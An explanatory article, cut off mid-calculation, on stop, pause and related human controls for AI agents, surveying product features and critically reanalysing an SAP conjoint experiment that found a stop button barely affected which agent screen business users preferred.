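# Stop and pause controls for AI agents, and how much users value them

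## What does it mean to stop or pause an AI agent, and what other controls sit beside it?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and software tools to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. People use agents to write code, fill in web forms, order goods and update business records, often while they do other things. Most agent products let the person stop or pause the work partway, usually with a button or a key. Business users consistently ask for this control, but when Paimann, Valarini and Juhl tested it in an experiment at the software company SAP, it had only a small effect on which agent people preferred (*Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*, 2026).

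AI agents have no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and note that even the leading AI companies stress different things. OpenAI's definition is about accomplishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's is about a language model directing its own process and tool use. Under both definitions, the user no longer directs each step, and the steps have effects outside the conversation. A chatbot's mistake usually produces only a wrong sentence, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that the same mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer.

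### A freight booking, step by step

Suppose a dispatcher at a furniture maker gives an agent this job: get fourteen pallets from Leipzig to Lyon by Friday for under €1,500.

An agent's model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot carry out an action such as a booking by itself. The harness is ordinary software around the model that passes it information, runs the actions it requests and can refuse to run them. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the harness as the scaffold that manages context, tools, state and control flow. A tool call is one action the agent takes through software, such as searching a database, sending an email or making a payment.

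The harness sends the model the dispatcher's request and a list of available tools (a carrier search, a booking system, email and a company card). The model answers with a tool call, a short structured request to search for carriers. The harness runs the search and returns the quotes to the model, which makes another call, perhaps to check that the cheapest truck has a tail lift. Further calls book the truck, pay the deposit and email the warehouse a loading time. When the model replies without a tool call, the loop ends and the dispatcher reads a confirmation.

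Anthropic's *Agent loop* calls one round trip of this kind a "turn", and a complex task can take dozens of tool calls over many turns. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's user guide for its coding agent, uses "turn" for a longer stretch that includes several rounds of calls. Anyone comparing how often people cut an agent's turns short has to check which meaning each source uses.

Most of the risk in this job comes after the search for carriers, when the agent commits the company by booking one and paying the deposit. So the value of halting the agent depends heavily on which step it has reached.

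### Stop, pause and takeover

A stop ends the agent's current run, which will not continue unless someone starts it again. A pause suspends the run so it can resume where it left off. Either one is an interruption if a person triggers it while the agent is working. In a takeover, the person interrupts the agent and does the next steps by hand. For example, a dispatcher might halt the agent at a carrier's booking form and type in the delivery address herself.

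Real products don't clearly separate stopping from pausing. In Claude Code, pressing the Esc key halts the agent at once, cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for an instruction. If the user then types "carry on", the stop has worked much like a pause. Users can also type a correction without halting anything, and the agent takes it in when the current tool calls finish. The experiment by Paimann and colleagues also combined stopping and pausing in a single feature, which was either present or absent.

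What the harness should do with a half-made booking when someone presses stop is an engineering problem of its own.

A user's stop is also different from a developer's kill switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an emergency brake at OpenAI, in which an automatic monitor reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This brake is for OpenAI's own staff, so it doesn't help a user such as a dispatcher whose agent is about to hire the wrong truck.

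### The controls beside them

People in this field use the word "control" loosely, for things a person could have separately. For example, *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026) includes the option to stop or pause at any time, human input before critical business decisions, and users' awareness that they are accountable under the single principle that a human is always in control.

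An activity display shows some or all of the agent's status, next steps, reasoning and sources. Paimann and colleagues, who call this transparency, tested three versions on screens for a logistics employee planning how to load trucks. The simplest had only a loading indicator. The middle version listed tasks and their current status, and the fullest added next steps, data sources, reasoning and an option to view details. A display can't stop the agent, but it may give the dispatcher a reason to press stop, for instance when the next step shown is a booking to the wrong depot.

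With an approval prompt, the agent cannot proceed until a person says yes. The freight agent might search freely but hold every booking for the dispatcher's consent. Claude Code's Manual mode works this way for file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). Recent versions start in Auto mode instead, where a classifier checks most of the actions the agent attempts and blocks any that look risky, without asking the user. Users see far fewer prompts, but if they disagree with an action the classifier allowed, they have to notice it and step in without being asked.

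An agent-initiated pause also leaves the work waiting for a person, but the agent halts itself to ask a question or offer a choice. For example, it might find two trucks that can deliver by Friday, one cheaper and the other with a better record of arriving on time. The agent needs the person's preference, which it has no way of knowing, more than it needs permission.

An accountability cue is a notice that reminds users that the decision is theirs, or warns them that a recommendation is uncertain. All the screens in the SAP experiment carried a standard disclaimer, and the stronger version added a warning to recommendations marked as low confidence. Undo reverses an action the agent has already taken. Claude Code saves a snapshot of a file before editing it so the user can restore it, but Anthropic warns that these snapshots cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases. Similarly,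 the dispatcher can restore yesterday's loading plan in a second, but getting out of a contract with a haulier depends on the haulier's cancellation terms.

| Control | Who acts | When | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Person | During a run | That the run is going wrong |
| Pause | Person | During a run | That something needs checking before the agent goes on |
| Takeover | Person | During a run, then in the agent's place | How to do the next steps by hand |
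| Activity display | Interface shows, person reads | Before, during and after actions | What a sound run looks like |
| Approval prompt | Agent or harness asks, person answers | Before a particular action | Whether that action is right |
| Agent-initiated pause | Agent halts, person answers | Between actions | The missing fact or preference |
| Accountability cue | Interface shows, person decides | Before relying on a recommendation | How to check the recommendation |
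| Undo | Person | After an action | That the action was wrong and is reversible |

To stop, pause or take over from an agent, a person has to notice a problem, unprompted, before the damaging tool call runs. With an approval prompt, the software determines when the prompt appears and what decision it requests. Taking over also requires the skill to continue the task. Lassiter and Bent cite user research by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over.

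Designers tend to group these three together. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems from research papers, commercial products and open-source projects. They collected screenshots of individual interface elements and clustered them by function into six recurring patterns. One pattern, "control transfer", includes interruption and takeover. For example, users of OpenAI's Operator hover over the agent's browser window to take control, while users of a research tool called Cocoa have a toggle that assigns a step to the agent or to themselves.

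The activity display is a separate pattern that shows the agent's thoughts, plans and actions. Approval prompts fall mostly under user-written rules, since users can set when the agent must ask for approval. In "watch mode", the agent works on a sensitive page, such as a bank's website, only while the user directly supervises it. The remaining patterns are agent memory that users can inspect and edit, and sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for the agent's actions.

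Undo is not one of the six patterns, but Feng and colleagues raise it within control transfer as an open design question about what should happen to actions that are in progress or just completed when someone interrupts the agent. None of the six patterns covers accountability cues. Grouping takeover with interruption makes sense for describing interfaces, because a takeover has to begin with an interruption. It is less helpful for understanding what people value, since someone who wants to finish a form herself needs a different feature from someone who wants to abandon the task.

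### Five levels of autonomy

How much a stop matters also depends on what else the person can do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. They treat this as a choice for the developer, separate from how capable the agent is, and they name each level after the role that remains for the user. For the dispatcher, the levels would look roughly like this:

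1. **Operator.** She plans the shipment and makes the booking. The agent looks up rates or suggests carriers when she wants help.
2. **Collaborator.** She and the agent share the plan and work in parallel. She can edit its work and take over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and comes to her for preferences and expertise. She can pause it at a particular step and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
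4. **Approver.** The agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires her consent.
5. **Observer.** The agent does everything. She can read its activity log, and her only control is an emergency off-switch.

At the operator level there is little to stop, because the agent does nothing until the user invokes it or accepts its suggestion. Collaborators and consultants have other controls besides a stop or pause, but observers don't. The approver is in nearly the same position as the observer for long stretches. She can refuse the agent's requests, but Feng and colleagues describe no way for her to redirect it between them. If she spots a problem that no approval rule anticipated, a stop is probably her main control, assuming the product includes one.

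Feng and colleagues think that the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and leave the design of the off-switch as an open question. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses their scale to sort companies' internal agents by risk, and places it in a line of such scales going back to a ten-level one for remote-controlled undersea work. ARC's one-line definition of the observer includes only the ability to monitor and omits the off-switch.

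### What products offered at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of stop controls in actual products. The researchers recorded 45 fields of information about each of 30 prominent general-purpose agents, including one for emergency stop and shutdown mechanisms. They worked from public material such as documentation, websites, demos and published papers, and sometimes opened accounts to look at the interfaces, but they did not test how the agents behaved. They invited the developers to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The results therefore show which controls companies describe, but not whether those controls work.

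Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to stop or pause them. Four ran autonomously with no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. The other six fall into neither group. Some may be products to which a stop option hardly applies, such as chat assistants that perform one set of actions and then wait for the next message.

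Stop controls were more common than full displays of an agent's activity. Staufer and colleagues found that ten agents showed detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed traces. Five offered some form of watch mode.

These figures describe products as of December 31, 2025. The June 2026 conference version of the *2025 AI Agent Index* has the same numbers for stopping and pausing, and the index's website still carried the 2025 edition that month. Individual entries can go out of date. For example, the Claude Code entry records that users must give permission for shell commands and file edits, but according to Anthropic's guide, terminal sessions start in Auto mode from version 2.1.283 onwards.

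Browser agents gave users the least opportunity to intervene. Staufer and colleagues single out Perplexity's Comet and an agent from the company Browser Use, which gave users no way to intervene between making a request and the end of the run. (The paper's text counts Browser Use as a browser agent, but the project's own list puts it under enterprise products.) Neither is among the four agents without a documented stop, perhaps because a user could abort the run but not steer it. The paper doesn't make this clear, so neither is a proven case of an agent with no stop button.

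On enterprise platforms, where a company builds agents for its own processes, many deployed agents start work when an email arrives or a database record changes, so a run can begin with nobody watching. Six of the 30 could run this way with no human involvement during the task. Staufer and colleagues found that on some of these platforms the only options are to stop all the agents or withdraw the deployment, so a dispatcher who wanted to halt one bad booking, for example, would have to halt everyone else's shipments too.

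## How much did a stop button change which agent people preferred?

Paimann and colleagues studied whether customers care about a stop button. They first asked small groups of professionals what they expect from an agent. Then they had a larger group choose between pairs of screens, some with a stop/pause button and some without.

### What people asked for

The project began with a one-hour workshop, where 21 people listed what would make an agent good to work with. They were developers, software architects, product owners and data scientists who already knew AI systems and had volunteered. Five AI experts grouped the answers, and the researchers combined them with published work to produce eight principles of good agent design, each with three to six criteria.

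Next, 22 people in similar jobs ranked the eight principles in a paper survey. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction*, the companion paper on these early stages, reports that human control ranked highest, with 65% of respondents putting it in their top three and 40% putting it first. Reliability and safety followed with 60% in the top three, then data privacy and awareness of the user's context with 45% each, and transparency with 40%.

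In a group this small, the five-point gap between human control and reliability is a single person. (Neither 65% nor 40% works out to a whole number of people out of 22, but both do out of 20, so a couple of respondents probably skipped the ranking.)

The survey also covered the specific criteria under each principle. For the principle of human control, 95% required that a person confirm any critical business decision before the agent takes it, and 86% required that a person keep ultimate authority, "with the ability to intervene, override, or disengage the agent". Only 40% required that a person always remain accountable for what the agent does.

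The 86% is the survey's closest measure of support for a stop button, but it is an imprecise one because the criterion also covers overriding an agent and having authority over it. High percentages were also common. For example, 95% of respondents wanted to be able to add specialised agents to a task or remove them, even though only 15% put the principle behind that criterion (the agent as a collaborative partner) in their top three. So people could call something a requirement without ranking it highly.

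Paimann and colleagues then interviewed twelve people about what they meant by control. Interviewees mostly wanted a say in critical business decisions, such as spending above a set limit, choosing a supplier and anything that affects employees, but didn't want to supervise every step. They talked about final approval, confirmation steps and ways to stop the agent. The researchers write that participants "consistently emphasized" the need to interrupt agents, but don't say how many of the twelve raised it.

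### Twelve versions of one screen

Paimann and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment to measure how much a stop button matters relative to other things people might want, which asking people what they require doesn't reveal. In this kind of survey, people choose between versions of a product whose features vary at random. Marketing researchers adopted the method early because it is far easier to have customers judge hypothetical cars or hotels than to build prototypes of each, according to *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019).

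The SAP experiment covered only the top-ranked principle, human control. Three features varied across its screens for a logistics employee loading trucks:

| Feature | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop/pause | Absent | (none) | Present |
| Activity display | Simple loading indicator, no other information | Tasks and their current status, but no detailed reasoning or data sources | Detailed information on status, next steps and data sources, plus reasoning and a "View Details" option |
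| Accountability cue | Standard disclaimer | (none) | Standard disclaimer plus a warning message on "Low Confidence" recommendations |

The researchers drew a prototype screen for each of the twelve combinations of stop (two levels), display (three levels) and cue (two levels).

The features differ in size, since the stop button is one control and the full display adds several kinds of information at once. The experiment can't separate the effects of each kind, so we can't tell whether people wanted the reasoning or would have been happy with just the next steps. People may also have liked the accountability cue for different reasons. Some may have cared about being responsible for the decision, while others may have found it useful to know which recommendations were uncertain.

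The researchers count a display as a form of control, although transparency is a separate principle on their list. They reason that users need to understand what is happening before they can intervene. The criteria for human control also include people knowing what steps the agent intends to take before it takes them.

In all, 107 respondents made 1,139 choices. A sample-size formula in the paper implies twelve choices per person, or 1,284 in total, so about one choice in nine is missing. Twelve is not an unusual number. Bansak and colleagues gave their respondents 15, and report that people from common online survey panels can make as many as 30 without a detectable drop in the quality of their answers.

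### From one choice to a percentage

Suppose a respondent sees two of the twelve screens. Screen A has the full display but no stop/pause button, while Screen B has the button but only a loading indicator. Both carry just the standard disclaimer, and the respondent picks A.

We can't learn much from that choice alone, because A and B differ in two ways. But the features vary at random from pair to pair, so over many choices, screens with and without a button have a full display about equally often, and the same is true of the low-confidence warning. If people still pick the screens with a button more often, the cause is either the button or chance. The same experiment can measure the effects of the other features in this way.

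Paimann and colleagues turned the choices into numbers with a conditional logistic regression (or conditional logit). This model gives each feature a score, adds up the scores on each screen, and converts the totals into a chance of being chosen. Health researchers use it too, for instance in *Preference for sublingual immunotherapy with tablets in a Spanish population*, a study of allergy treatments. For two screens the formula is:

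chance of choosing A = exp(A's total) ÷ (exp(A's total) + exp(B's total))

Here "exp" is the exponential function. Two screens with equal totals each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and the predicted chances move further from 50% as the gap between the totals grows. Statistical software finds the scores that make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

The published results imply scores of about 1.97 for the full display, 0.97 for the low-confidence warning and 0.21 for the stop/pause button, with the lowest level of each feature set at zero. Screen A therefore totals 1.97 and screen B totals 0.21, and the model predicts an 85% chance that a respondent picks A. Without the button, B would total zero and A's chance would rise to 88%, so in this comparison the button adds two or three respondents in every hundred to B's share.

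Researchers usually summarize a conjoint experiment with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. The AMCE is how much changing one feature changes the chance that people choose a version, averaged over the other features. As Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, that average includes the randomly varying features of the rival version. For the stop button, the AMCE is how much adding the button changes the chance that people choose a screen over a randomly drawn rival, averaged over every combination of the other features.

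Paimann and colleagues define the AMCE in nearly the same words, but their figures match a slightly different quantity, which is how far a feature raises a screen's chance of being chosen above 50% when the rival screen is otherwise identical. The evidence is that their confidence intervals are lopsided in percentage points but become symmetric when converted back into scores.

Effects on this scale can't exceed 50 points, so 38 is very large. The scale also shows small effects at their largest, because a button can most easily change a choice when nothing else separates the two screens. Averaged over mixed pairs like A and B, the effect of the stop button would be somewhat smaller than the published figure, so comparing that figure with AMCEs from other experiments slightly overstates the button's effect.

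### The results

| Change to the screen | Effect, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Implied chance of beating an otherwise identical screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading indicator replaced by full activity display | 37.79 | 31.93 to 41.94 | 88% |
| Low-confidence warning added | 22.46 | 15.92 to 28.17 | 72% |
| Stop/pause added | 5.11 | 0.00 to 10.12 | 55% |

Paimann and colleagues chart the middle level of the display but give no number for it in the text. They also don't discuss how much of the 38 points comes from a plain task list and how much from the reasoning, next steps and sources.

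The order of the three effects is clear because their intervals don't overlap. The upper end of the stop button's interval, about 10 points, is well below the lower end of the accountability cue's, about 16.

It is much less certain whether the stop button had any effect. The interval for its effect starts at zero, and the p-value is 0.0502, which means that if the button made no difference to anyone, an experiment like this would still produce an effect at least this large about 5% of the time. The paper's main text calls all three effects statistically significant, but a footnote says the stop "barely fails" the conventional 5% threshold and passes only a looser 10% one. The result would be weak evidence for a small effect even if the p-value were 0.0499.

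The experiment reversed the survey's ranking of intervention and accountability. In the survey, 86% required the ability to intervene and only 40% required that a person always be accountable, but in the experiment the accountability cue had more than four times the effect of the stop button. The features don't match the survey criteria exactly, since a warning about low confidence differs from a rule about who is responsible. Still, anyone who used the survey to decide which feature to build first would have chosen the wrong one for this screen.

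The interviewees also poorly predicted which display people would prefer. They thought that detailed explanations matter most to new users and that experienced users would rather have speed. But the respondents in the experiment, who were all experienced with AI at work, preferred the fullest display by a wide margin. The experiment was unlikely to detect a preference for speed, though, because choosing a screen takes no longer when the agent shows more.

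### How to read a five-point effect

A 55% chance of being chosen doesn't mean that 55% of people want a stop button. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study on another subject, notes that an average marginal component effect (AMCE) is not a majority preference. It combines which way people lean with how strongly they feel, so it can point in the opposite direction from the majority.

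The conditional logit model has the same limitation. *Implementation preferences for the management of sexually transmitted infections*, a South African health study that used the model, notes that its results describe an "average" individual. Everyone in the SAP experiment might have leaned slightly towards the button, or 10% of respondents might have chosen it every time while the other 90% didn't care. The 90% would then have chosen it about half the time, which also gives a total of 55%.

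This arithmetic puts a rough upper limit on how many people treated the button as essential. At the top of the interval, people chose a screen with a stop button over an otherwise identical one about 60% of the time. If everyone else was indifferent to the button, only about a fifth of respondents could have always chosen it. The true number could be higher if many people actively avoided the button, though it's hard to see why they would.

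Most people can prefer an attribute that has little effect on their choices. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a candidate's handedness. If right-handed voters preferred right-handed candidates when all else was equal, a huge majority of voters would prefer them. This would hardly affect elections, because real candidates also differ in ways that voters care about far more, so the AMCE of being right-handed would be close to zero.

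Something similar could easily have happened with the SAP screens. Twelve screens make 66 possible pairs, and the stop button is the only difference in just six of them. If every pair came up equally often, those six would account for about 100 of the 1,139 choices. In the rest, either both screens had the same stop setting or something else differed too. Paimann and colleagues don't report separate results for the six pairs, so the estimate for the stop button depends heavily on choices in which people could attend to the display instead.

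They also report no test of whether people value the features more in combination. Their model adds the features' scores, so a stop button is worth 0.21 whether the screen shows detailed reasoning or only a loading indicator. If, as they argue, people must understand what an agent is doing before they can intervene, a stop button should be worth more beside a full display. The twelve screens include every combination needed to check this, though 107 people may be too few for a clear answer.

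The results also don't show how much of one feature people would trade for another. The full display had about seven times the effect of the stop button, but that doesn't mean a customer would give up seven features as appealing as the stop button to get it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* makes the general point that differences between such effects put them on a common scale but don't measure what people would trade.

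### Checking the result

Paimann and colleagues analysed the data in several other ways, and the large effects of the full display and the accountability cue held in all of them.

Testing several effects in one experiment raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. With four estimated effects (two of them for the display), the p-value for the stop button would rise from 0.05 to 0.20, and the paper reports that its effect is no longer significant after the correction. The other effects held up, both under this correction and under adaptive shrinkage, a less crude method that pulls noisy estimates towards zero.

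They also checked for fatigue. The results were stable when they limited the analysis to each respondent's first six choices and when they tested whether the effects changed from one task to the next. So the stop button's weak effect is probably not due to people getting bored and paying less attention to small details.

Finally, the researchers removed the fastest 10% of responses, which might come from people clicking without looking, and the slowest 10%, which might come from people who had wandered off. The effect of the stop button again lost significance. Discarding a fifth of the data makes any estimate less precise, and that alone can easily make a borderline result lose significance, so this doesn't show that the effect came from careless respondents. The paper doesn't report the size of the effect after the cut, which would have been more informative than whether it was significant.

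The underlying problem is the sample size. The study's 107 respondents exceed the minimum of 62.5 given by the paper's formula, but Paimann and colleagues point out that this rule of thumb ignores how precise the estimates need to be. Molitor and colleagues explain that a study with too little data may measure important effects too imprecisely to support a conclusion, and that even its significant estimates may be exaggerated or have the wrong sign. This hardly matters for the full display, because an effect of 32 points would lead to the same decision as one of 42. It matters more for the stop button, where the interval runs from an effect too small to notice to one that a product team might well act on.

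### Who chose, and what they saw

All 107 respondents already used AI in a business setting and were familiar with using or building agents. Some came from inside SAP and others from an outside recruiting platform, but the paper doesn't give the number from each. Paimann and colleagues limit their conclusions to people who already work with AI tools. Newcomers, who may be more nervous about letting an agent act on its own, could value a stop button differently.

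The respondents were mainly developers, software architects, product managers, consultants, business analysts and designers. The paper's list of roles doesn't include logistics staff, so most of them were judging a tool for someone else's job. They were also only choosing a screen, with no real trucks to load and no consequences if the agent made a mistake.

The study tested only one scenario, truck loading. The researchers modelled it on a real business use, which makes the choice more lifelike than one between abstract descriptions, but the same ranking might not hold for an agent that pays invoices or edits customer records. The screens also had to follow SAP's design guidelines, which limited how the researchers could represent each feature. A different button or a less polished display might have produced different numbers.

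Testing only three features risks what Bansak and colleagues call masking. When a profile leaves out something people care about, they may infer it from what they can see. None of the SAP features described how good the agent was at loading trucks. A stop button doesn't suggest competence, but respondents may have taken a screen full of reasoning and sources as a sign of a more competent agent. If so, part of the 38 points reflects a preference for competence rather than for the display.

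Paimann and colleagues did not analyze the results by subgroup, which they say would need a larger sample. They also did not account for respondents' location, industry, company size, role or experience with agents. So the experiment can't show who, if anyone, cared a great deal about the stop button.

SAP has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its own business agents, which its *AI agents* page advertises as Joule Agents. All three authors work for SAP, and the company's design rules shaped the screens. None of the three results obviously favours SAP's products, and the authors reported the stop's weak result even though their interviews had led them to include it. Even so, a study by an outside team using other screens would be a better check than more analysis of the same 1,139 choices.

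The authors suspect that respondents may not have understood what the pause button did. This is one of several possible explanations for its small effect.

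## Why might people ask for a control that barely changes their choice?

Paimann and colleagues suggest that respondents may not have understood the stop button, but there are at least seven other possible explanations for its small effect. The reason matters to anyone designing an agent. A company loses little by leaving the button out if business users don't care about stopping an agent. But if they ignored the button because they assume every agent has one, leaving it out could anger customers the first time an agent goes wrong.

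### An unclear button

The screens showed an agent helping a logistics employee load trucks. A respondent could reasonably wonder whether pressing stop would freeze a calculation, discard a half-finished loading plan or hold a truck at the dock.

Confusion of this kind would reduce the button's measured effect. If only half the respondents understood the button and the rest ignored it, the effect among those who understood would be about 10 points instead of 5, which is still less than half the effect of the low-confidence warning. The two effects would be equal among people who understood the button only if more than three quarters of the sample had missed its purpose. That is unlikely, because the respondents were developers, software architects and consultants who already knew AI agents.

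People confused by the button may also have worked it out after seeing it several times, in which case its effect should have grown during the survey. Paimann and colleagues checked for changes from one choice to the next and found stable results. This is only weak evidence against confusion, because seeing more pictures of a button doesn't necessarily teach anyone what it does.

A cheap experiment could test whether confusion about the button hid a strong preference for it. Researchers could show a random half of respondents a caption such as "Stops the agent before it assigns the next truck", then ask everyone at the end what the button does. If confusion did hide a strong preference, the button's effect on choices would be much larger in the half that saw the caption.

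### A picture in which nothing goes wrong

Respondents judged still pictures of an agent at work, so they could not experience the benefit of a stop button, which is useful only when a run goes wrong. The full display let them read the agent's reasoning and sources, so they got some of its benefit while choosing.

The small effect fits this explanation, but so would many other results, because no respondent saw a failed run for comparison. The existing data allow a partial check, because some of the twelve screens showed a low-confidence warning, which hints at trouble. If trouble makes people want a stop button, the button should have added more on screens with the warning than on screens without it. Paimann and colleagues don't report this comparison.

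A better test would show respondents short recordings. Half would watch the agent load every truck correctly, and half would watch it put pallets for Lyon on a truck to Hamburg. Both groups would then choose between agents with and without each feature. Seeing a mistake may make people want every safeguard more, so the researchers would need to check whether it raised demand for the stop button more than for the warning.

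### An agent that only recommends

In the scenario, the employee was responsible for the shipments and the agent supported her. The warning feature was about the agent's "recommendations", so many respondents probably pictured an agent that proposes a loading plan and waits for an answer. An employee who dislikes the plan can ignore it, so a stop button would save her only a little waiting.

This explanation would account for all three results. The features that offered reasoning, sources and a low-confidence warning did well, and all of these help someone decide whether to accept a recommendation. The stop button did badly, as we would expect if it doesn't help with that decision. The explanation also fits the interviews, in which people wanted the final say on important decisions without supervising each step.

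Still, some respondents may have imagined an agent that acts by itself. Paimann and colleagues call the feature "stop/pause agent actions" and write about interrupting the agent's workflow, which suggests that the agent does more than show a proposal on a screen.

An experiment could separate the two readings by changing one sentence of the scenario. Some respondents would read that the agent proposes a plan for them to approve, and others that it assigns the pallets and releases the trucks itself. Both groups would see the same screens. If respondents saw the stop button as redundant, its effect should be close to zero for the agent that proposes and much larger for the agent that acts. The low-confidence warning might lose some of its value with the agent that acts, since a warning is less useful to someone with no decision to make.

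### One small button against a panel of information

The full display changed the screen much more than the stop button did. In a conjoint experiment, a feature's measured importance depends on how widely the researcher varies it. Price will look unimportant if the experiment compares €100 with €110, and decisive if it compares €100 with €1,000.

A feature also tends to look more important when the researcher adds intermediate levels, even if the best and worst levels stay the same. Adding two intermediate levels has shifted conjoint estimates about as much as tripling the range. The SAP display had one intermediate level and the stop button had none, which may have given the display a small extra advantage.

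Like the stop button, the low-confidence warning had only two levels. It was also a single message, yet its effect was more than four times the button's. The difference in number of levels may therefore explain much of the gap between the button and the display, but it doesn't explain why the button had a much smaller effect than the warning.

Researchers could make the comparison fairer by splitting the display into features that can each be on or off: next steps, reasoning, sources and the option to view details. They could also compare a simple stop button with one that adds a list of what the agent has already done and lets the user resume from the same point. If people valued the second version much more, the original result would reflect the particular button more than how people value stopping agents in general.

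### A feature people take for granted

People may assume they can stop any software by closing the window or cutting the connection. If so, they would expect to be able to stop an agent even when its screen has no stop button.

Car safety shows a similar pattern. In interviews with 928 American drivers, 86% called safety a very important consideration in choosing a vehicle (McCartt and Wells, 2010, *Consumer Survey about Vehicle Choice*). But someone who thinks all new cars are about equally safe will choose between them on price or size. Marketing researchers have used car safety since the 1960s as an example of a feature that people consider important but that doesn't determine which product they buy.

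The best-known theory of such features comes from Noriaki Kano, a Japanese quality researcher. Kano, Seraku and colleagues (1984), in *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality*, argued that how well a product performs and how satisfied its user feels are two separate dimensions. They tried out the idea in a consumer survey about television sets and table clocks. Berger, Blauth and colleagues (1993), in *Kano's Methods for Understanding Customer-defined Quality*, explain the main categories with examples from cars:

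- **Must-be:** good brakes don't please anyone, because drivers expect them, but poor brakes quickly make drivers dissatisfied.
- **One-dimensional:** better fuel economy makes drivers more satisfied and worse fuel economy makes them less satisfied.
- **Attractive:** a radio antenna that retracts by itself may please drivers who would never have missed it.
- **Indifferent:** some drivers don't care whether the car has a cigarette lighter.

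Calling a stop button a must-be feature, like brakes, does not explain why it won so few choices. In its simple form, Kano's model predicts that if people expect a stop button and dislike not having one, they will heavily penalise a screen that lacks it. But the SAP results imply that a screen without the button would still win about 45% of the time against an otherwise identical screen that had it.

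The model could still hold if respondents didn't believe that the control was really missing, just as people assume a car has brakes even if its advertisement doesn't mention them. However, respondents saw the screens in pairs, and in 36 of the 66 possible pairs only one screen had the button, which should have made its absence easier to notice. Even respondents who noticed could have assumed that there was some other way to stop the agent. That assumption isn't always safe, since four of the 30 products in the *2025 AI Agent Index* ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

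The obvious way to test whether people take a stop control for granted is to tell them there isn't one. Some respondents would see a screen with no button, as before, and others would see the same screen with the line "You cannot stop this agent once it has started". If people had been assuming they could stop the agent, those who saw the added line should choose the agent far less often.

Researchers could also use Kano's own questionnaire, which asks people how they would feel if a product had a feature and how they would feel if it didn't. The five answers to each question run from "I like it that way" to "I dislike it that way". A stop button is a must-be feature for someone who answers that it must be there and that they would dislike not having it. It is an attractive feature for someone who would like to have it but feels neutral about its absence.

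This questionnaire is easy to run but not very reliable. In *Kano Analysis*, Chapman and Callegaro (2022) tested it on features of a hypothetical phone with 10,638 respondents, and asked some of them the same question twice within seconds. Of those who first answered "I expect it", only 39% gave that answer again, and about as many switched to "I like it". This is a serious problem here because the difference between those two answers often separates a must-be feature from other kinds. They also found that the categories may be unstable in samples of fewer than 200 people, so a group the size of SAP's would be too small. They recommend asking about current behaviour instead. For example, a researcher could ask people how they last stopped a program that was doing something they didn't want.

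### An average that hides differences between screens

The value of a stop button may depend on how much the screen shows about what the agent is doing. Paimann and colleagues argue that users have to understand what an agent is doing before they can intervene, which suggests that the button is more valuable beside a fuller display. Someone could also argue the reverse, that people most want a way to stop the agent when they can't see what it is doing.

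Here are three invented patterns for the number of percentage points that the button adds:

| Display on the screen | Button needs information | Button replaces information | Display makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading indicator only | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Task list and status | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Full display | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| **Average** | **5** | **5** | **5** |

An experiment that reports only the average can't distinguish these patterns, yet they imply different benefits from adding a stop button. Suppose a company has already decided to build the full display because that feature did best. A stop button would then add 12 points if it works only when users also have information, but nothing if it is a substitute for that information.

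Paimann and colleagues report no interaction between the features (an interaction means that one feature's effect depends on the level of another), so any of the three patterns could have produced their five-point figure.

An average can also hide differences between people. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) gives an example from an experiment about immigration. On average, an immigrant's country of origin seemed to make little difference, but respondents with high ethnocentrism (a strong preference for their own group) may have favoured some countries over others. Even a narrow confidence interval around zero therefore shows only that a feature has a weak effect on average, and the stop button's interval isn't narrow.

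SAP's sample is probably too small to reveal an interaction. If each display level supplies about a third of the information, the button's estimated effect at any one level would have a standard error (how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance) of about 4.5 points. The standard error for the difference between two levels would be about 6.3 points. A study with that much error would detect even the invented 12-point difference less than half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 230 respondents.

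If a reanalysis found no significant interaction, that wouldn't show that the display doesn't matter, because, as *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* points out, a nonsignificant interaction isn't evidence that the interaction is negligible. That study used an equivalence test instead. The researchers decided in advance the largest change in a feature's effect they would consider negligible, then tested whether the real change was smaller. A follow-up on stop buttons could set the limit at, say, three points and recruit enough people to test it.

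### Too few respondents

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so we can work out the standard error of the stop button's effect from its published interval:

standard error = (10.12 − 0.00) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 2.6 points

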